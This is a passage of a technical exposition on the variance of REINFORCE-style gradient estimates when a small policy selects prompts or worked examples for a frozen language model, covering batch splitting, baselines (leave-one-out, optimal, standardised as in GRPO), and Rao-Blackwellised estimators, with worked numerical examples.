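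$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid x_i).$$

The paper's equation is easy to misread because its left-hand side is the expected reward on a single question, while its right-hand side averages over different questions. The average estimates the gradient over questions and selections together. With $N = 20$, a batch contains 20 questions, each tried once, so the program receives only one reward per question from that batch.

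This works because the policy shares its parameters across questions. It runs each problem and each candidate example through BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a vector, and then through one linear layer:

$$h(\cdot) = W\,\mathrm{BERT}(\cdot) + b, \qquad \pi_\theta(e \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(h(e)\cdot h(x)\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\big(h(e')\cdot h(x)\big)}.$$

The $b$ in this layer is part of $\theta$, not a baseline. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, so the policy gives higher probability to examples whose vectors align with the problem's. BERT stays fixed, and training changes only $W$ and $b$. An update after one problem therefore also shifts the probabilities for every other problem, especially those with similar vectors.

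Training goes through the 160 problems in batches of 20:

1. The program sets the batch's loss to zero.
2. For each problem, the policy draws two examples from a pool of 20.
3. GPT-3 receives the examples and the problem, and returns an answer.
4. The program compares the answer with the correct one, sets $r$ to 1 or −1, and adds $-r \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ to the loss.
5. After the last problem in the batch, the Adam optimiser updates $W$ and $b$ with a learning rate of 0.001.

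The paper treats the two draws in step 2 as independent, which is correct only if the program can draw the same example twice.

Lu and colleagues set GPT-3's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness in step 3. They trained for at most 30 epochs, or passes through all the problems. With eight batches per epoch, that is at most 240 updates and 4,800 queries, over a thousand times fewer than Active Question Answering used.

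The policy gets little feedback for its size. The linear layer has 768 outputs, so with BERT's usual 768-number vectors as input, it has about 590,000 trainable parameters. Two draws from 20 candidates have 400 possible outcomes, and training tries at most 30 of them on each problem. PromptPG can only do well if what it learns about an example on one problem carries over to other problems.

### Adding up the loss or averaging it

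The formula for PromptPG divides by $N$, but the algorithm sums the losses without dividing. For a batch of 20, the gradient it computes is therefore 20 times the average. This scaling doesn't change the gradient's direction or the estimate's relative error. But with plain gradient ascent, a learning rate chosen for averages would produce steps 20 times too long, and doubling the batch would double the step length.

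Adam divides gradients by their recent size, so a constant factor of 20 mostly cancels, and PromptPG would train in almost the same way with either convention.

The choice between a sum and an average matters again when a program adds anything with its own scale. The later version in *ding.policy.prompt_pg* averages over 64 samples and clips gradients longer than 5. With a sum and the same limit, clipping would begin once the average gradient was longer than 5/64, about 0.08. The true gradient in the running example has length 0.14, so the program would shorten nearly every update. The same file gives its bonus for randomness a weight of 0.01. Summing the reward term but not the bonus would make the bonus 64 times weaker relative to the reward term.

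### Where the noise in a batch comes from

Most programs can draw $n$ actions for each of $N$ questions, which covers both systems. Write $Z$ for the estimate from one query, with a known baseline $b$ subtracted from the reward:

$$Z = (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x), \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Z_{ij}.$$

Take one question first. Its $n$ estimates scatter around that question's own gradient, $\nabla_\theta J_x$, and their average has $1/n$ of the variance of a single one. But $\nabla_\theta J_x$ also differs from question to question, and it scatters around the overall gradient $\nabla_\theta J$. The scatter within a question averages zero whichever question came up, so it is uncorrelated with the scatter between questions, and the two variances add. Averaging over $N$ independent questions then divides the total by $N$:

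$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[V_{\text{between}} + \frac{1}{n}\,V_{\text{within}}\Big].$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of $\nabla_\theta J_x$ over questions, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of $Z$ for a given question, averaged over questions. More draws per question reduce only the within part, so $V_{\text{between}}/N$ would remain even with unlimited draws.

Now fix the total number of queries, $Q = Nn$. Substituting $N = Q/n$ gives

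$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) = \frac{n\,V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}}{Q}.$$

The within part no longer depends on how the program divides its queries, because every query uses a fresh action either way. The between part grows in proportion to $n$. One draw per question is therefore best, or tied for best if all questions have the same gradient. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove the same result for the whole covariance matrix, so extra draws per question cannot reduce the variance in any direction of the parameter space.

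### Two questions that disagree

We now add a second question to the running example, with the probabilities for A and C swapped, so the frozen model is right with probability 0.3 after A, 0.6 after B and 0.9 after C. The two questions are equally common, and the policy still chooses each example with probability 1/3.

Suppose first that the policy ignores the question and has only the three parameters $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$, much as Diao and colleagues learn one set of prompt tokens for a whole task. The gradient is (0.1, 0, −0.1) for the original question and (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for the new one. These cancel, so the gradient of $J$ is zero. This is correct because any fixed choice of example now scores 0.6 on average. Each gradient is still 0.14 from their mean, so $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.02.

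For the within part, take a baseline of 0.6. Every score has a squared length of 2/3, and the average of $(r - 0.6)^2$ is 0.24, so the average squared length of $Z$ is 0.16. Subtracting the squared length of the question's own gradient, 0.02, leaves $V_{\text{within}} = 0.14$. With 80 queries to spend, the variances are:

| | 80 questions, one draw each | 20 questions, four draws each |
|---|---|---|
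| Between questions | 0.02/80 = 0.00025 | 0.02/20 = 0.00100 |
| Within questions | 0.14/80 = 0.00175 | 0.14/80 = 0.00175 |
| Total | 0.00200 | 0.00275 |

With four draws per question, a program would need 110 queries to match what one draw per question achieves with 80. The extra noise comes from batches that contain too many questions of one kind. If 13 of the 20 questions are of the first kind, the update moves towards A, although A is no better than C overall.

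If a policy has separate parameters for each question, the gradients from different questions no longer cancel. The policy can then learn to choose A for one question and C for the other, which would raise $J$ from 0.6 to 0.9. $V_{\text{between}}$ falls to 0.01, and the totals become 0.0019 for one draw and 0.0023 for four. PromptPG lies between these cases, because its policy reads the question but the gradients from all questions act on the same $W$.

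Averaging gradients over a batch preserves the changes that help with nearly every question. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, found that 99.8% of the trained rewriter's top rewrites began with "What is name". Before REINFORCE training, only nine of the rewrites began that way. A clue about the writer who influenced Gandhi became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" They suspect that the opening helps because almost every answer in the dataset is a name. If so, the gradients for different clues would have pointed in the same direction for those first three words.

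### When more draws are worth having

Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the split by training a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 with either one answer to each question or eight answers to each of an eighth as many questions. Both runs used the same fixed baselines, taken from pass rates that came with the dataset. The variance was higher with eight answers at every one of the 20 training steps. The gap was wider when the questions came from several subjects than when they were all mathematics, as the formula predicts when gradients differ more between questions. They approximated the variance from Adam's running averages rather than measuring it directly. The policy wrote the answers itself, with no frozen model involved, but the algebra is the same.

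A November 2026 experiment seems to show the opposite. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with 128 answers per update and questions picked at random. Accuracy was 40.9% when each update used 32 questions with four answers each, and 41.6% when it used four questions with 32 answers each.

The difference comes from the baseline. GRPO uses the mean reward of all the answers to a question, so the model learns nothing from a question whose answers all get the same grade. That happened to 62% of questions with four answers and 31% with 32, so drawing more answers made more questions usable. When Koyluoglu picked questions that were likely to produce mixed grades, the ranking reversed, and 32 questions with four answers each did best, at 42.9%. These are averages of two runs, and the first gap is under a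 point, so the reversal is better evidence than either ranking alone.

The running example has the same exception. With no baseline, 80 single draws have a variance of 0.0050. Four draws for each of 20 questions, with each draw using the mean reward of the other three as its baseline, have a variance of 0.0035. Repeated draws are thus better than having no baseline, but worse than already having a good one. PromptPG gets most of the benefit of a good baseline without having to estimate one, because its rewards of 1 and −1 act as a baseline of 0.5. This is close enough to 0.6 that single draws would have a variance of 0.0021 in the original units.

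Prices can also favour repetition. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that a language model must process a new prompt before it can answer, whereas further answers to that prompt can reuse the work. Suppose each new question costs $c_0$ and each draw costs another $c_1$. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}.$$

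In the example where the policy ignores the question, $n^* \approx 2.6$ if a new question costs as much as a draw. Using three draws per question would then give 17% lower variance than using one draw per question for the same money.

This saving is hard to get when the policy's action changes the prompt. PromptPG puts its worked examples before the problem, so two selections for the same problem give GPT-3 prompts that differ from the start and leave little to reuse. The saving would be larger for two different problems that got the same examples.

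### A small training set that comes round every epoch

The variance formula assumes that every batch draws fresh questions from $D$. PromptPG uses the same 160 problems up to 30 times, so its batches estimate the gradient of a different objective, the average expected reward on those 160 problems.

For that objective, the repetition reduces noise. Each epoch contains every problem exactly once, so no problem can turn up too often by chance. In a single batch of 20 drawn without repeats from 160, the between-problem part of the variance is 12% smaller than the formula gives. Over a full epoch, that part would vanish if the policy stayed the same.

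The 160 problems are also a sample, which the program draws only once. Suppose 86 of them resemble the first question in the example and 74 resemble the second, which is an ordinary imbalance. A policy that ignores the question now has a small but steady gradient towards A. Always choosing A would score 62% on the training problems but only 60% on new ones. This imbalance pushes the policy in the same direction in every epoch, whereas an imbalance in a single batch does little harm because the next batch may lean the other way.

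A policy that reads the question can also learn the quirks of individual problems. How much this matters seems to depend on the policy and the amount of data. Buck and colleagues trained first the answerer and then the rewriter on the same 99,820 clues. The answerer alone scored 3.4 F1 points higher on the training clues than on the validation clues, and this gap hardly changed after REINFORCE. Chen and colleagues trained a newer rewriter on the same dataset. Its reward eventually fell on the validation clues but not on the training clues, which they took as a sign of overfitting. With 160 problems, a rising training reward is weak evidence of progress unless accuracy on separate problems also rises.

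More training problems should help with this, but PromptPG's accuracy peaked at around 160 problems and then declined. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the algorithm's failure to use the extra problems efficiently.

Repeated epochs do have one clear advantage for a program that draws a single action per question. Each problem still gets up to 30 draws over the course of training, and the later ones come from a better policy than 30 draws at the outset would have. The program can also remember how each problem went. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, keep a running estimate $\hat v(x)$ of the success rate on every question and use it as the baseline. After each reward, they update it with

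$$\hat v(x) \leftarrow \hat v(x) + \eta\,\big(r - \hat v(x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is larger when the policy has changed a lot since the question last came up, so that old rewards count for less. The program subtracts the old value of $\hat v(x)$ before it makes this update. The baseline therefore doesn't depend on the current action, and the estimate stays unbiased.

Such a memory works much better for 160 problems than for a large dataset in which most questions appear once. Choi and colleagues note that it holds no data on a question that has not yet appeared, so it needs either several epochs of training or a round of queries before training starts. Even eight initial queries for each of PromptPG's problems would add 1,280 queries to a budget of 4,800.

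## Variance of the estimate and how baselines reduce it

Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate much less noisy without any extra queries. In the running example, a baseline of 0.6 cuts the variance of a single estimate from 0.38 to 0.14, so it takes 7 samples instead of 19 to bring the noise down to the size of the gradient.

Write $s$ for the score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, and take a single question $x$. If the baseline $b$ is independent of the sampled action, then

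$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,s\big] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] - \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \nabla_\theta J_x,$$

because the score averages to zero. The baseline may therefore depend on the question, on rewards from earlier in training, or on the rewards of other actions drawn independently. It must not depend on the action whose reward it adjusts. Suppose a program subtracted the frozen model's success rate with the chosen example. The difference would average zero for every candidate, and the policy would learn nothing.

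For a fixed number $b$, the variance is the average squared length of the estimate minus the squared length of its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big((r-b)\,s\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla_\theta J_x\|^2.$$

Only the first term contains $b$. At the uniform policy, where all score vectors have the same length, it is proportional to the average of $(r-b)^2$. A baseline of 0.6 lowers it from 0.40 to 0.16.

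The effect is clearest for candidate B, which is exactly average. Without a baseline, every correct answer after B moves the policy towards B, and only draws of A and C move it back. With a baseline of 0.6, B's reward minus the baseline is 0.4 six times in ten and −0.6 four times in ten, so the updates from B's own draws average to zero.

### Coding rewards as 1 and −1

PromptPG's rewards of 1 and −1 are equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the usual 0-or-1 reward $r$ and doubling the result, since $2r - 1 = 2(r - \tfrac12)$. The doubling multiplies both the variance and the squared gradient by four, so it does not change how many samples the program needs.

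Whether 0.5 is a good baseline depends on the accuracy. With an average reward of $p$, the average of $(r-b)^2$ is $p(1-p) + (p-b)^2$:

| Accuracy $p$ | No baseline | $b = 0.5$ (rewards of 1 and −1) | $b = p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

Near 50% accuracy, coding rewards as 1 and −1 is as good as knowing the true average. At 95% it leaves about five times as much noise as $b = p$. Below 25% it is worse than no baseline at all, so a developer who switches to this coding on a very hard task makes the gradient noisier. (The coding also affects how soon a policy settles on a few actions, which is a separate problem.)

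A single baseline can't fit questions of different difficulty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the frozen model answers half the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. With the overall average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the mean squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.25 on every question. Using each question's own average reward as its baseline reduces this to 0.0475.

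### The baseline with the lowest variance

The average reward looks like the natural baseline, but it isn't always the best one. Expanding the first term of the variance gives a quadratic in $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^2\|s\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big].$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

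The best constant baseline, $b^*$, is an average of rewards weighted by $\|s\|^2$, where $s$ is the gradient of the action's log-probability. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) derived it for problems with many steps and showed that any other constant baseline $b$ adds exactly $\mathbb{E}[\|s\|^2]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) proves the same two results for language-model agents, with a separate baseline for each state.

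At the uniform policy all scores are equally long, so $b^*$ is the average reward, 0.6. That changes once the policy has learned something. With probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), drawing A gives a score with a squared length of 0.06, while drawing B or C gives 1.46. The rare draws cause most of the noise, so the best baseline lies closer to their rewards:

| Baseline | Variance | Samples until noise equals the gradient |
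|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 20 |
| Average reward, 0.81 | 0.107 | 13 |
| Best constant, 0.51 | 0.077 | 9 |

By luck, PromptPG's implicit baseline of 0.5 would be almost perfect here.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are only two candidates, a good one that always leads to a correct answer and a bad one that never does, and the policy picks the good one 90% of the time. The gradient for the good candidate's parameter is 0.09. With the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline, drawing the good candidate gives an estimate of 0.01 and drawing the bad one gives 0.81. With the best baseline, 0.1, both draws give exactly 0.09, so the estimate has no variance.

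In 1990, Peter Dayan found that the best baseline for two actions weights each action's average reward by the probability of the other action. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recount that researchers widely believed that the average reward was a good baseline but had not proved it. Williams had found no basis for choosing one baseline over another. Weaver and Tao proved that the average reward is the best constant baseline in a certain limit, for tasks in which an action affects rewards far into the future. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward when the program heavily discounted later rewards, and very close to the average when it hardly discounted them.

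That limit does not apply here, because one action earns one reward. The expected reward for a question is the baseline that minimises variance only under an extra condition, though Xu and Ding state the result without it. As a practical version of this condition, Greensmith and colleagues say that the average reward is a good baseline if the reward and the squared length of the score are nearly independent. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) also derives conditions under which the expected reward is optimal. In the running example, the condition fails as soon as the policy starts to favour A, because good candidates then have short scores.

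For a policy that writes text, the squared length of the score tends to grow with the number of tokens, so the best baseline gives more weight to the rewards of long texts. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this weighted average for language models. The main obstacle is that the baseline requires a separate score for each sample, whereas ordinary training code computes only the gradient of the whole batch. Computing these separate scores takes a lot of computation for a large model but little for a policy as small as PromptPG's linear layer.

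### Estimating a baseline from rewards

The program has to estimate the average reward, because neither it nor the weighted average is known in advance. The estimate that takes the least compute is a moving average of all past rewards. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a strong choice that needs no extra parameters. The moving average adds no bias as long as it leaves out the current reward, but it is the same for easy and hard questions.

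Another option is the mean reward of the current batch, $\bar r$. This mean does contain the current reward, with a weight of $1/n$ if there are $n$ samples. The other rewards are independent of the action and contribute nothing on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i - \bar r)\,s_i\big] = \Big(1 - \frac1n\Big)\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

Subtracting the samples' own mean multiplies the average estimate by $(n-1)/n$, which halves it for two samples and reduces it by 5% for twenty. If every question has the same number of samples, the direction stays correct and a larger learning rate makes up the difference. Weaver and Tao's algorithm has a similar flaw, because it includes the current reward in the running average it subtracts. On a one-step problem, this shrinks the tenth estimate by a tenth and the thousandth by a thousandth.

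A leave-one-out baseline avoids the shrinkage. For each sample, the program averages only the other rewards:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) advocated computing each sample's baseline from the other samples of the same input, and used this method to train a network to solve the travelling salesman problem. The baseline needs no extra samples, and it adapts to each question's difficulty. Ahmadian and colleagues brought the method to language-model training under the name REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO).

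Such a baseline is itself noisy, since it averages only $n-1$ rewards. For one question in the running example and a uniform policy, the variance of the averaged estimate is:

| Draws for the question | No baseline | Leave-one-out | Known baseline of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 32 | 0.0119 | 0.0046 | 0.0044 |

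With two draws, a leave-one-out baseline is hardly better than no baseline. The noise in $b_i$ raises the average of $(r-b)^2$ from $p(1-p)$ to $p(1-p)\,n/(n-1)$, while without a baseline the average is $p$. Leave-one-out therefore helps only if the accuracy $p$ is above roughly $1/n$. If the frozen model answers a question correctly one time in ten, four draws with a leave-one-out baseline give a noisier estimate than four draws without one.

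A learned value function, a second network that reads the question and predicts the reward, can be a better baseline when samples are scarce. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) proves a bound on the gradient's variance in terms of the baseline's mean squared error, so baselines can be compared by that error. In the running example, the mean of three other rewards has a squared error of 0.24/3 = 0.08. A network whose predictions are typically off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, and a mean would need 24 sampled rewards to match it. *$V_{0.5}$* uses a general-purpose value model as a prior for the baseline when there are few samples per question.

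A network that accurate is hard to train on only 160 problems. Because the answerer is frozen, the program can instead ask it each question several times with no worked examples and use the resulting accuracy as the baseline. This accuracy doesn't depend on the policy's action, and it stays valid throughout training because the frozen model doesn't change. But it becomes a worse baseline as the policy improves, because the expected reward moves further from the unaided accuracy.

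### The estimator in Black-Box Discrete Prompt Learning

Diao and colleagues call their method Black-Box Discrete Prompt Learning (BDPL). For each batch of sentences it draws $I$ prompts, sends every prompt with the same sentences, and computes a loss $L_k$ for each prompt, where lower is better. Its gradient estimate is

$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\big(L_k - \bar L\big)\,s_k.$$

This looks like the estimator that subtracts its own mean, but with an odd divisor. In fact it is leave-one-out. If $b_k$ is the mean of the other losses, then $L_k - \bar L = \frac{I-1}{I}\,(L_k - b_k)$, and substituting this gives

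$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k}\big(L_k - \bar L\big)\,s_k = \frac{1}{I}\sum_k \big(L_k - b_k\big)\,s_k.$$

Dividing by $I-1$ exactly undoes the shrinkage. All $I$ prompts are evaluated on the same sentences, so a hard batch raises every loss, and this effect largely cancels out.

The formula for the score is stranger. BDPL stores the probabilities of the $V$ candidate tokens directly, without a softmax. If it draws a token with probability $p$, the paper gives the score as $1/p$ for that token and $-1/p$ for every other token. The average for any one component is then

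$$1 - (V - 1) = 2 - V,$$

which is −98 for a vocabulary of 100. It ought to be zero, or at least harmless. The paper gets this result by treating the drawn token's probability in two incompatible ways, as a free number in one component and as 1 minus the other probabilities in the rest.

The error is harmless in BDPL. The faulty score equals $2/p$ for the drawn token, minus $1/p$ for every token, including the drawn one. After each step, BDPL projects the numbers back to the nearest valid probability distribution. Shifting every entry by the same amount doesn't change the result of this projection, so the $1/p$ part has no effect. The remaining part is twice the ordinary score, which is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. The error would matter if a program clipped the gradient, or passed it through Adam, before projecting.

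The factor $1/p$ may help explain why Diao and colleagues saw training become unstable with large vocabularies. Even without the doubling, a token with probability 0.01 produces a score of 100, whereas a softmax keeps the length of every score below 1.5. Larger vocabularies contain more such low-probability tokens.

Larger vocabularies also weaken the signal, with or without a softmax. For a uniform policy over $K$ candidates with the same average and spread of quality as A, B and C, the best baseline is 0.6. Even with that baseline, the noise takes 7 samples to fall to the size of the gradient for $K = 3$, 75 for $K = 20$ and 395 for $K = 100$.

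### Dividing by the standard deviation

Some programs also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to write prompts for a frozen model. For each input, their program draws several prompts and converts their rewards to z-scores by subtracting that input's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. They argue that this is needed because inputs differ in difficulty. When rewriting sentences in another style, for instance, some need only a few changed words and earn high rewards easily. RLPrompt trains with soft Q-learning, but GRPO later applied the same standardisation to a policy gradient.

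Subtracting the mean only affects noise and scale. Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns to do. With many samples per question, the mean approaches $J_x$ and the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{J_x(1-J_x)}$, so the average update for a question is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r - J_x}{\sqrt{J_x(1-J_x)}}\;s\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta J_x}{\sqrt{J_x(1-J_x)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{J_x}.$$

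GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{J_x}$ instead of average accuracy, where $J_x$ is the probability of a correct answer to question $x$. Raising accuracy on a question from 90% to 100% adds 0.64 to that question's term, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.20. Davis and Recht (2025) derived this objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* for language models that write their own answers. The derivation uses only $J_x$, so it also holds when a frozen model does the answering.

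GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each question's rewards can change which prompt the policy learns to prefer. Suppose a policy must use one prompt for two equally common questions. Prompt D has a 60% success rate on both. Prompt E has a 100% success rate on the easier question and 15% on the harder one, an average of 57.5%. If the policy starts by choosing each prompt half the time, its success rates are 80% on the easier question and 37.5% on the harder one. Switching from D to E gains 0.40 on the easier question and loses 0.45 on the harder one, so plain REINFORCE moves towards D. GRPO multiplies the gain by 2.5 and the loss by about 2.07, making them 1.00 and 0.93, so it moves towards E.

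The reweighting depends strongly on the number of samples. Davis and Recht give an exact formula for finite samples, and it produces these weights for a question at 95% accuracy relative to one at 50%:

| Samples per question | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.33 |
| 32 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.29 |

With two samples and rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO standardises unequal rewards to 1 and −1, while equal rewards contribute nothing to the gradient. A leave-one-out baseline gives the same values, so GRPO with two samples is plain REINFORCE with that baseline. As the number of samples grows, dividing by the standard deviation increasingly magnifies the weight of a single wrong answer among many correct ones.

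That is a drawback if there is little to learn from an easy question. If the frozen model answers a question correctly 95% of the time whichever example it gets, the gradient for that question is zero and its updates are pure noise. Without the division, the variance of this noise is about a fifth of the variance for the running example's question with a good baseline. With the division and many samples, the two variances are roughly equal.

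Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one of these objectives over plain accuracy. (Dividing by the variance instead would give nearly the log-odds of a correct answer.) They add that the choice of objective makes no difference with a single question, or when the policy is flexible enough to be optimized for each question separately. It matters most for methods like BDPL, which learn one prompt for a whole task, and less for those that choose an action for each question.

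### What better baselines have achieved in language-model training

*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is the clearest recent test of the weighted baseline. It combines leave-one-out with weights based on each sample's gradient, and compares this method with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and another variant of REINFORCE at a fixed learning rate. The weighted baseline had the best accuracy on all four benchmarks and the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, but that ratio was still about 13,400, so a great deal of noise remained. The method also includes a correction for the penalty on drifting from the starting policy, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

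*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the variance of a related estimator with and without a baseline. The baseline lowered the variance in every task. It mattered most with few samples per question, and the two variances seemed to converge with enough samples. The paper acknowledges that the mean reward can be a suboptimal baseline but considers the optimal one too complicated to compute in practice.

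Ahmadian and colleagues found that reducing variance further is not always worthwhile. PPO uses a learned value function both as a baseline and as a substitute for part of the reward. The substitution lowers variance but adds bias. When they varied how much of the reward the value function replaced, training worked best with no replacement and got steadily worse with more. A simple policy gradient with a learned baseline beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and leave-one-out beat PPO on every dataset and model.

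Their explanation is that a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradient is not very noisy to begin with. The same should hold for a policy that starts as a capable language model and writes advice. It doesn't hold for PromptPG, whose linear layer starts untrained and chooses among 20 examples.

All three studies trained the model that writes the answers, so their results make baselines look more useful than they are with a frozen model. When a policy writes the whole answer, the answer is the action, and a fixed checker gives it the same grade every time. With a frozen model, the answers vary even when the action is the same, and a baseline can't remove that randomness. In the running example, it accounts for 0.12 of the 0.14 variance that remains after subtracting a baseline of 0.6. The other 0.02 comes from which candidate the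 policy drew.

### Replacing a sample with its average

If the program had access to $q(x,a)$, the frozen model's probability of answering correctly after action $a$, it could use $q(x,a)$ in place of the 0-or-1 reward. This would remove most of the remaining noise without changing the mean of the estimate. In the example, the variance would fall from 0.14 to 0.02, so one sample would give as precise an estimate as the average of seven samples with the 0-or-1 reward.

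This is an instance of Rao-Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the information. As Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, explains, the guarantee follows from the law of total variance. For an estimate $g$ and any partial information $T$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid T]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid T)\big].$$

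Both terms on the right are non-negative, so the averaged estimate $\mathbb{E}[g \mid T]$, where $T$ is the question and the action, never has higher variance than $g$.

A program can also average over actions instead of answers. With only three candidates, it could query each one once and weight the results by the policy's probabilities. The variance is then 0.040, compared with 0.047 for three random draws with a known baseline and 0.077 for three random draws with a leave-one-out baseline. This estimate needs no baseline because the weighted scores sum to zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change it.

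Trying every action is rarely practical. *The Weakest Link* (2026) averages over an entire vocabulary, often 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, when training a small language model to imitate a larger one. This is possible because a formula gives the immediate reward of each token. A frozen model that only returns answers would need a separate query for every candidate.

*Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) presents an estimator that draws several distinct actions and weights them so that the result stays unbiased. This helps most once a policy has become confident. If three actions A, B and C have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, four draws with replacement are all A 41% of the time. The three repeats add no information if the frozen model is deterministic, but if its answers are random, they improve the estimate of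 A's average reward.

The objective's penalty for drifting from a starting policy requires no queries, because it depends only on the policy's own probabilities. A program can therefore average it over all possible next tokens. Paxton describes an estimator that does this, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025. It made training more stable, but common open-source libraries did not include it. The method would work just as well with a frozen answerer, although it does not reduce the noise in the answers.

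The most direct way to reduce the variance from sampling answers is to use the frozen model's probability of the correct answer as the reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) does this with a model that reasons before it answers. The method samples the reasoning, then uses the probability of the reference answer given that reasoning as the reward. If there is only one correct way to write the answer, the objective is the same as with 0-or-1 rewards and the variance is lower. Some variance remains because the reasoning is still sampled. A frozen model can supply this reward only if its interface returns the probability of a text that the caller provides.

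Answers with several acceptable wordings are harder to score. In *RLPR*'s (2025) example, a three-token reference answer has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first probability to 0.05 would make the product five times larger, although the difference may only reflect a preference for a synonym. RLPR therefore uses the mean of the token probabilities, which would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55. The mean tracked answer quality better than the product did, but it is not the probability of a correct answer, so a policy trained on it no longer follows the gradient of accuracy. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the reference answer's probability with a leave-one-out baseline. The logarithm also changes the objective, because raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

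## Noise and error in the frozen model's answer reward

The reward of 0 or 1 depends on more than the action, because the frozen model may answer the same input differently each time and the grader may misjudge the answer. Random answers make the gradient estimate noisier but leave it unbiased. Grading errors can do more harm because they can change which actions the policy learns to choose.

### How much of the noise comes from the frozen model

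For a single question, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big(q(x,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[q(x,a)\,(1-q(x,a))\big].$$

The first part is the variation in success rate between actions, which the policy can learn from. The second is the randomness that remains once the action is fixed. In the running example with a uniform policy, the success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.06, and the average of $q(1-q)$ is $(0.09 + 0.24 + 0.21)/3 = 0.18$. Three quarters of the reward's variance therefore comes from the frozen model.

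Scarlatos and Lan found this noise in RetICL. Many of the wrong solutions they inspected contained simple arithmetic errors or swapped variables, which they attribute to the frozen model rather than the chosen examples. The estimator already allows for random rewards. Huang, Anupam and colleagues (2025) assume a deterministic reward in *RAPID* for simplicity, but note that their policy-gradient method extends unchanged to random ones.

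An obvious remedy is to send each action to the frozen model $k$ times and average the rewards. With a budget of $m$ queries, the program can then afford only $m/k$ actions. In the running example with a baseline of 0.6, each action's estimate has a variance of 0.02 from the choice of action and $0.12/k$ from the answers, so the average over the batch has variance

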